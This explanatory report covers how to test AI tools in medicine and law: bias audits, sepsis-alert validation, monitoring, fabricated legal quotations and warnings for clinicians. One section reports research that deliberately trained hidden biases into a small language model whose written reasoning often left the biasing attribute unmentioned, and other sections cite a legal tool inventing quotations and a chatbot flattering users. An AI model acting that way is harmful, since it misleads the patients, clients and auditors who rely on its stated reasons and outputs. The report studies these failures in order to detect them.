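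Evaluators should use current guidelines to judge whether a difference in advice is justified, because a difference can seem reasonable and still be wrong. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race in medicine. Public opinion is also an unreliable guide. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), 500 people reviewed differences in how models behaved when playing characters from various groups. Female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected to the stereotype, and another thought that it "definitely fits".

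Names also complicate the measurement because they suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. Using many names for each group, as Keita and colleagues did, prevents one unusual name from skewing the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of race from that of class. Testers can separate these effects better by varying one signal at a time.

Keita and colleagues separated the effect of a résumé's stated gender from that of its wording. In their main test, the male résumés also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". For 300 résumés, they therefore added versions that paired a man's name, title and pronouns with the female wording, and the reverse. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Attributing the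 whole gap to the name would have greatly overstated its effect.

Equal treatment of a group is weak evidence of fairness if the tool hasn't recognised the group, so recognition is also worth checking. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' backgrounds from full profiles, the models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time.

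A harder objection to answer is that artificial cases differ from real ones. A bare profile with an explicit label may draw more attention to an attribute than a real file would. But artificial cases can also hide bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context to a hiring task. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Buyers can best answer the objection by entering their own past cases through the product itself, with the attribute where staff would normally record it.

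Cases chosen because they show a difference can't be used to estimate how common bias is. Alexander and colleagues found 506 such cases after rewriting scenarios up to three times in search of a significant gap, and they say this number doesn't estimate how often bias occurs.

Finally, a tool can give the same advice for both cases in every pair and still serve one group worse. Changing only the race in a patient's file would not have exposed the bias in the cost-based tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the tool did not use race explicitly. Swapping names in a transcript would also miss errors made before the transcript exists, such as a scribe's errors in recognizing accented speech or the interpreter mistakes that scribes copied into notes in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. A paired test can show that an attribute changes the advice, but checking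 whether the advice is equally good for everyone also requires comparing error rates between groups on real cases.

### Planting a bias to test the audit

An audit that finds no bias may have missed it. Researchers can estimate how likely that is by training a known bias into a model and checking whether auditors find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace did this in October 2026 (*How to Train Your Model Organism*) with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that answered multiple-choice medical questions. They trained the model to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

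The training examples favoured the biased answer when the attribute was present and the original answer when it wasn't. Wang, Bau and Wallace then kept the 163 versions in which training had produced the bias. For age and race, a version qualified if it chose the biased option in at least 60% of test cases with the attribute and at most 30% of those without it.

An AI agent audited each version, told only that the model might be biased. It saw ten of the model's answers, could test its own cases for up to 15 turns, and then described any bias it had found. A second AI model scored the description from 1 to 5 against the true bias. The agent did best on race, then gender, then age.

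The likely reason is that the models' written reasoning did not always mention the attribute. It mentioned race in 79% of the answers biased by race, gender in 44% of those biased by gender, and age in 9% of those biased by age. An auditor who relies on a tool's explanations could therefore miss the biases they leave out. The agent also tended to stop early, using an average of 3.4 turns when it could only question the model.

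Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped find the race bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find. In one case, that tool produced an answer that mentioned lithium, a drug the patient was not taking, so the agent looked for a lithium bias and never tested age.

The age bias shifted the model's choices by at least 30 percentage points. A paired test with 100 cases would almost certainly have found it if the testers had varied age and recorded how aggressive the treatment was. But they could easily have varied only sex and race and missed it. An audit report should therefore list the attributes and kinds of advice tested, because a finding of no bias applies only to those.

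These figures come from an AI auditor testing a research model, so human auditors testing a commercial product could do better or worse. Every version it tested had a planted bias, so the study can't show how often the auditor would report bias in an unbiased model.

Few buyers can train a biased model, but they can test their marking in a similar way. Keita and colleagues copied the text written about each man into the matching woman's version and confirmed that their word measures then showed no difference. A hospital could also create a known difference by deleting the recommended scan from 20 of the version B answers, without telling the people who code them, and counting how many of the 20 they record as not recommending the scan.

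## Do error rates measured in tests hold once a tool is in use?

Error rates often change once a tool is in use, even when the test was sound. A hospital with sicker patients, or one that orders blood tests later, gives the same software different data. Suppliers also change products without announcing it. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they were still testing the tool. People adapt to a tool too. Doctors may treat patients earlier because of an alert, or stop reading alerts that are usually wrong.

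### The Epic sepsis alert at Michigan

Epic Systems, whose health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis alert in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, and random guessing would give 50%.

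In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

Set to fire at a score of 6, the alert flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

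In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says the two AUCs differ because the two teams defined sepsis differently, not because Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic identified cases only from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital, since a warning about a patient already receiving treatment changes little.

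In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a second Michigan team (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at how timing affects the model's accuracy. Accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so prescribing them could raise a patient's score.

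Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and found that it improved patients' outcomes. Both findings could be true, because an alert that ranks patients poorly may still prompt some useful checks while raising many false alarms.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. In the four-site test by Wong and colleagues, its AUC was 82% to 92%, broadly similar to the 83% to 86% Epic had reported.

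Two other 2026 studies tested version 2 while staff could not see its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, used 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, which had trained the model locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the general version, with no local training, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. These are the results per hospital visit:

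| Where | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 63% | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 2, trained locally | 82–92% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, trained locally | 89% | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | 2, general version | 86% | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly better at ranking patients, but most of its alerts are still false. The table's rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose different thresholds and the 2021 study defined sepsis differently. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the same scores had an AUC of 94% under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 89% under the usual research definition (Sepsis-3, used in the table) and 85% under a public health definition. The Medicare definition gave the highest AUC but a positive predictive value of only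 7%, because fewer than half as many patients meet it as meet the research definition.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues ignored everything after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that often signals suspected sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 80% and 90%. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC fell from 89% to 75% when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order.

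Local practice can change the error rate even when the model is the same. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as misses, the alert's sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% at Emory and to 42% at Michigan. A hospital that runs blood counts faster would have fewer of these misses.

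Silencing repeat alerts can also worsen a tool's performance. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the burden on staff, but when the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 62% to 53%, little better than guessing. They think false alarms soon after a patient arrived silenced later alerts that were needed. The AUC might fall less for a version trained on local patients, so a hospital should test the silencing rule on its own past data before adopting it.

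### Testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that no single outside test can show that a model will work everywhere. Researchers often choose test data because it is available, and many models use inputs that depend on how a hospital delivers care. Youssef and colleagues question how a tool for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

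They propose that each hospital test the tool on its own past records, then run it silently on current patients, adjust it, and repeat the test at intervals after launch. The sepsis results support this proposal. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals, which suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

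Youssef and colleagues don't estimate how much work this would take, but the study by Dutta and colleagues gives an idea. The team matched the model's inputs to local records, trained the model on about 250,000 past visits and ran it silently for five and a half months. They also wrote database queries to identify sepsis under three definitions, and checked the queries by reading 35 patient records.

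Testing is harder for small hospitals because they see too few patients with sepsis. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 such patients. The two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham had a combined 102 during the study. At that rate, they would need about 20 months if they tested together, or more than three years each if they tested separately, and the product could easily change in that time. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones, but they would lose some of the local detail that the proposal is meant to provide.

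Local tests probably shouldn't replace outside tests entirely. A hospital that has already paid for a tool may not publish a bad result, and hospitals that use different definitions can't easily compare results. A published outside test revealed how poorly version 1 of Epic's tool performed at Michigan, and Epic announced local tuning after the criticism. Outside tests are still useful for exposing poor performance, while local tests are better for deciding whether and how to switch a tool on.

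### Monitoring after launch

Silent testing is the best starting point for monitoring because nobody has yet acted on the tool's output. It can also reveal practical faults, such as a blood result that reaches the software too late. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an October 2026 editorial, points out that tests on old records can't reveal such faults. Most of the studies it introduces had not reached silent testing.

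After launch, experts can check a random sample of the tool's outputs for errors each month. If the tool raises flags, the sample needs to include cases it didn't flag, or the experts won't see what it missed. The experts' instructions should stay the same from month to month, since stricter checking would make the tool look less accurate than before.

A control chart helps separate real changes from chance. The tester plots each month's error rate and investigates if it falls outside these limits:

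p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the usual error rate and n is the number of outputs in each sample. If a scribe usually makes errors in 10% of notes and experts check 200 notes a month, the limits are about 4% and 16%. Chance alone would rarely produce a rate outside them.

Even so, a chart can be slow to detect a moderate rise in errors. If the true error rate rose to 15%, the rate in a monthly sample of 200 notes would exceed the upper limit in only about 31% of months, so detection would take about three months on average. With 50 notes a month, the limit would be 23% and the average wait about 16 months.

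Deciding in advance what will trigger a full retest also helps. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan for a hospital, with quarterly reviews and a full retest if the AUC drops below 72% or the condition's prevalence rises or falls by more than 10%. Few suppliers seem to plan this far ahead. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for monitoring after launch.

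### Asking the same questions every day

Another method is to ask the tool the same set of questions at regular intervals, so that a change in the error rate can't come from a change in the questions.

For its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading general chat systems every day for ten weeks. Staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These 22 questions covered subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

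Many of the answers were reliable, but an answer could be wrong one day and right the next, so a person who asked each question only once could have got either result. One model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout.

A chatbot's test results can change even when the supplier hasn't updated the product. If an unchanged chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time, then when it is asked on two different days, one answer will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time. Testers can measure this variation by asking each question several times on the same day. They also need to update the reference answers when the facts change, and to keep some questions private so that suppliers can't tune their products to the test.

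The same method would suit a specialised tool. A law firm could rerun 100 of its own questions every month and ask its supplier about any sudden change.

### When a warning prevents the event

Tools that predict harm pose a further difficulty for monitoring. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure may never fall, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

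Suppose a tool flags 180 of 1,000 patients, and 90 of those would have had the event without treatment. It misses another 10. The records will look very different if staff act on the flags and prevent 60 of the events:

| | Nobody acts | Staff prevent 60 events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event happens | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged, no event | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged, event happens | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 17% |
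| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |

The tool appears to have become worse even though it has become useful. If a supplier retrained it on these records, that could also lead it to classify the 60 patients as having been at low risk.

With sepsis, the bias can also run in the other direction. Under the research definition, patients count as septic only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts both orders can therefore help create the case it predicted, and Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results. They found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 went live, and all four sites had already been using version 1. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because prevented cases and extra diagnoses could cancel each other out.

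Evaluators can avoid some of this by asking whether patients do better with the tool. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined 14,254 hospital stays from the four months after one health system switched on Epic's alert. The researchers used models trained on earlier patients to estimate what would have happened without the alert. The death rate was 1.21%, against an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

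That is a one-third reduction in all inpatient deaths. Only about one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death to produce that reduction alone. Other changes probably account for much of the difference. For instance, the period after launch ran from August to December and so missed most of the winter.

Evidence for other sepsis alerts has similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two non-randomised studies that reported 17% and 19% fewer deaths. The 19% figure comes from comparing patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose doctors did not. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. Randomly choosing which wards receive the alerts would give more reliable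 evidence.

### Court cases and incident reports

Some errors become public only because they cause trouble. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, dealt with Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug offences. One of Howe's staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, a specialised legal tool from Thomson Reuters, to produce a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

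The sources were all real, but three quotations did not appear in them. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier decisions, and said the court had reversed a tougher sentence that it had actually upheld. Howe admitted that AI had generated the errors and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. His client had to wait for new briefs.

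Checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Magesh and colleagues did not test this product, which came out in August 2025. It also quotes a 2023 claim by CoCounsel's original developer, Casetext, that the tool "does not make up facts". The *Farris* case refutes such a claim for the later version. But it does not show how often the tool makes these errors, because nobody outside the company knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with it, or how many errors they corrected or filed without noticing.

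The number of public reports depends on four things:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported

A tool with 20 error reports from a million uses has a lower reported error rate than one with 5 from 50,000 uses. But comparing those rates would be unreliable if people notice one tool's errors more easily. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, so they have a good chance of catching fake ones. *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, 2026) reports that the court punished two lawyers over more than 24 fake citations. A symptom missing from a medical note is probably less likely to be noticed, because no opposing party is checking for it.

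Public databases add further delays and have their own counting rules. Howe filed his main brief in October 2025 and the court ruled in April 2026. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from AI, didn't create its entry, *Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris* (2026), until July. The database groups similar events under the first one reported, so the number of entries doesn't equal the number of errors. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* is a single entry about tools from many suppliers. The entry's AI-generated explanation concludes that harm has occurred at least indirectly, although the Auditor General of Ontario counted the errors in simulated consultations.

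Reports about medical devices have the same gaps. The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but staff may not connect a late diagnosis with an alert that never fired. A recall is stronger evidence because it means a company or regulator found a fault worth correcting, and it usually identifies the affected versions. The absence of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because a company that looks less carefully will find fewer faults.

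Incident reports are still useful for designing tests. After *Farris*, anyone testing a legal tool should check its quotations word for word as well as its citations.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The errors that reach a patient or a court are those that the reviewer misses:

error rate after review = tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If a scribe makes an error in 20% of notes and doctors catch 30% of those errors, 14% of the signed notes will still contain one. (This assumes one error per note, and that doctors add none of their own.)

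Doctors may catch fewer errors than suppliers assume. Handler describes 2025 research in which clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught at most about a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages.

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Doctors in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues noticed omissions in 18% of their own drafts, but without a second check nobody knows how many they missed. In the study by Bergman and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged errors in four times as many notes as unaided clinicians did. If every automated finding were correct, the clinicians would have caught errors in at most about a quarter of the affected notes, but clinicians in that study often disagreed about which errors were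 genuine.

A hospital can directly measure the share of errors that doctors catch if it keeps both the AI draft and the version the doctor signed. Independent reviewers check a random sample of drafts against the recordings, mark the errors, and count how many the doctor corrected. If doctors corrected 30 of 100 errors, the catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Notes that doctors signed before they knew about the check are best, since people who expect an audit are likely to read more carefully.

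## How should a tool's failures be reported to the people who use it?

Doctors miss many of the errors in AI drafts, and it might help to tell them where those errors usually are. The model card, the best-known format for describing a model's limits, mainly helps people decide whether to adopt the model. Someone who already uses a tool probably needs something shorter and more specific, though few experiments have tested this directly.

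### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish one or two pages about it. People had been discovering serious errors, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women, only after the models were in use. The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact address |
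| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect results |
| Metrics | The performance measures and thresholds, with reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | The test cases and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | The same for the training data, if the developer can disclose it |
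| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues that the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice |

Some of the card's content can help users directly. For example, a user can easily follow the paper's sample restriction, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". But the card describes a model, not the product built on it, and has no separate field for typical failures.

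The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with US hospitals and AI suppliers, has adapted the card for medicine. Its *Applied Model Card* describes a tool in a particular health care use. The "Warnings" block in CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has fields for known risks and limitations, known biases and the level of clinical risk. CHAI still calls the documents drafts, but its public registry includes a completed card for an Aidoc tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) has another health care version, the *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, which it revised to fit a US disclosure rule.

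### What buyers, users and patients need

CHAI expects its registry to help hospital teams that evaluate and buy AI. A buyer has weeks to compare products and needs the full card, the counting instructions and the results for each group.

A doctor with 20 notes to sign has a few seconds for each. The doctor needs to know which parts of a note are most likely to be wrong and what to check them against, and is unlikely to look this up in a registry.

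Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to help people affected by a model understand it and seek remedies. Patients can't do much with a sensitivity figure, but they know which medicines they take. A clinic could put this at the top of the visit summary: "Software drafted this note and your doctor reviewed it. Please check your medicines and allergies, and call us if anything is wrong." If a tool rejects someone for a job or a benefit, that person also needs to know who can reconsider the decision.

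### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A warning can help or harm, depending on whether people over-rely or under-rely on the tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as trusting a tool more than its abilities justify, for example by accepting incorrect outputs. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer with citations from CORA, a research tool. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases in which either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both, show how the doctors used the advice:

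| | Cases | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

The doctors therefore under-relied on CORA in 61 cases and over-relied on it in 17. A warning that made them 10 percentage points less likely to follow CORA in every case would have prevented about 5 of the over-reliance errors but also about 17 correct changes of mind, so accuracy would have fallen. With a less accurate tool, the same warning could have helped. A warning is most useful if it makes people doubt the tool mainly where the tool is wrong.

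### General disclaimers

The simplest warning is a fixed sentence saying that the AI can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

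This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than the title suggests. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The students gave the advice little weight even without a warning, which left little over-reliance to reduce. Since each case fitted both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning improved anyone's decisions.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that a general warning helped. In one of their experiments, 198 people sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by colour, with advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Before starting, half of them saw a screen warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was advising them, the warned group misclassified about 17% of the samples of that type, compared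 with about 30% for the unwarned group. The two groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning didn't cause noticeable under-reliance.

The participants could check the advice by looking at the picture, which is much easier than checking a note against a conversation from hours earlier. Even so, when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment and added a group without the AI, people with the AI made more errors than that group, despite the warning.

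A warning can also lower trust without changing decisions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The study tested flattery, so its findings may not apply to factual errors. However, the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result for false information, where a warning reduced general trust in AI but not the influence of specific false content. To show that its warning works, a supplier should therefore measure users' decisions as well as their trust.

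### Overall error rates

Vicente and Matute also tested the effect of stating the AI's error rate, in an experiment with 175 students. While the AI was advising them, students who had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the affected samples. Those told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those given no figure misclassified 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the phase with AI advice. Telling people how often a tool is wrong may work better than telling them how often it is right, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

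People can also rely too little on a tool even when they know how often it is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They would probably have scored much higher by following it every time. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

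An overall error rate can help someone decide whether to use a tool, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which lines of a note to check.

### Descriptions of specific failures

People work better with a tool if they can predict its errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with an online game about spotting defective objects. Players had an AI helper that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. Players who accepted everything would break even on average, so they could profit only by learning when the helper failed, for example on blue squares. Players learned this more easily when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule.

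Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the helper's accuracy to 85%. If the update only removed errors, players earned more. If it also introduced errors in new places, they earned less than players whose helper had no update, because what they had learned no longer applied. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

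Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850, but both are right on only 700 of the same cases. Compatibility is then 700 ÷ 800, or 87.5%. The update has fixed 150 errors but introduced 100 in cases where users had reason to trust the tool. Users could not learn about these new errors from the higher accuracy figure alone.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling people about an AI's failures could save them from learning these by experience. They recommend descriptions that are short and simple, cover only common or serious failures, and help the user decide what to do instead. Their 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds, either alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its failures. For example, a description might be that the AI confused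 two kinds of bird 80% of the time. Each description appeared only beside the cases it applied to.

On two of the three tasks, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people with only the AI, but each group had only about 25 members. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI usually mixed up. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these than people without AI, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage.

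The descriptions didn't help people correct the AI's errors on hotel reviews. Participants learned that the AI was right about only 40% of very short reviews, but they probably couldn't tell a fake review from a real one. Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI in other cases, where it was usually right. The averages are consistent with this, but the study reports no significant difference from the AI-only group.

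### Confidence scores, explanations and citations

A tool can also attach a signal to each output, such as a confidence score. Scores that don't match the tool's real accuracy can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for misleading scores, even when a higher score meant a less accurate answer. But they had repeated chances to learn from the results, whereas a doctor may never find out whether a particular note was right. Even accurate scores may not be enough. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when the researchers also adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities.

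Showing users that a tool is relying on the wrong evidence may not protect them from its errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One deliberately biased AI tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps on the X-rays showed that it relied on irrelevant features such as bone density. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, 61.7% with biased AI and 63.9% with biased AI and heat maps. The small improvement with the heat maps could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some patients.

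Later findings on explanations are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it by less than one percentage point more. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate answer changes by 12%. The AI's stated confidence had little influence on whether people changed their answers.

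Citations can mislead as well as help. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, doctors adopted the correct answer 77% of the time if they thought the sources supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought the sources supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The numbers for wrong advice are also small. Still, these results are a good reason to test whether a tool's citations support its answers.

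A tool could instead highlight the passages it is unsure about. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for doing this but warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted passages. The method is weakest when a model repeats the same fabrication, because the model then appears certain. *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) recommends flagging low-confidence cases for closer review but notes that few radiology tools in use do so.

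| Form of warning | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Reduced it in a simple task, no detectable effect on medical students | No clear increase in the simple task |
| Overall error rate | Reduced it when stated as "20% wrong" | Doesn't reliably prevent it |
| Specific failures | Reduced it for some cases, if users could judge them unaided | May reduce it in other cases |
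| Signal on each output | May reduce it where the signal is accurate, but can increase it when a wrong answer looks well supported | Can reduce it when a right answer looks well supported |

None of these experiments compared all four forms on the same task. For a scribe, describing specific failures is the most promising choice, because doctors were present at the consultation and can often correct the note themselves.

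### A sample failure notice

This notice is for an invented scribe, and all its figures are invented too. It would fit on half a page inside the product.

| Example Scribe 3.1 | Notice for clinicians |
|---|---|
| Tested | September 2026, on 400 randomly chosen drafts. This notice expires on 31 March 2027 or when the version changes. |
| How we counted | Two clinicians compared each draft with the recording and counted anything a doctor should correct before signing. |
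| Error rate | 72 of 400 drafts had an error (18%; 95% interval 14% to 22%). In 12 drafts (3%; 2% to 5%), it could have caused serious harm. |
| Typical failures | Wrong drug, dose or allergy: 14 drafts. Missing symptom, usually one mentioned late in the visit: 32 drafts. Planned test recorded as done: 9 drafts. |
| Other errors | 17 drafts, so read the whole note. |
| New in 3.1 | Recording planned tests as done. Version 3.0 rarely did this. |
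| Not tested | Children, telephone consultations and consultations with an interpreter. |
| Too few to judge | Patients with non-native accents: 9 of 31 drafts had an error (29%; 16% to 47%). |
| Before signing | Check drugs, doses and allergies against the record and your own prescriptions. Add anything the patient raised near the end. Correct any test that hasn't happened yet. |

The version and test date show whether the figures apply to the product the doctor is using. The line on what is new reflects Bansal and colleagues' finding. Without that line, a doctor who had learned to trust version 3.0 on tests would have no reason to start checking them.

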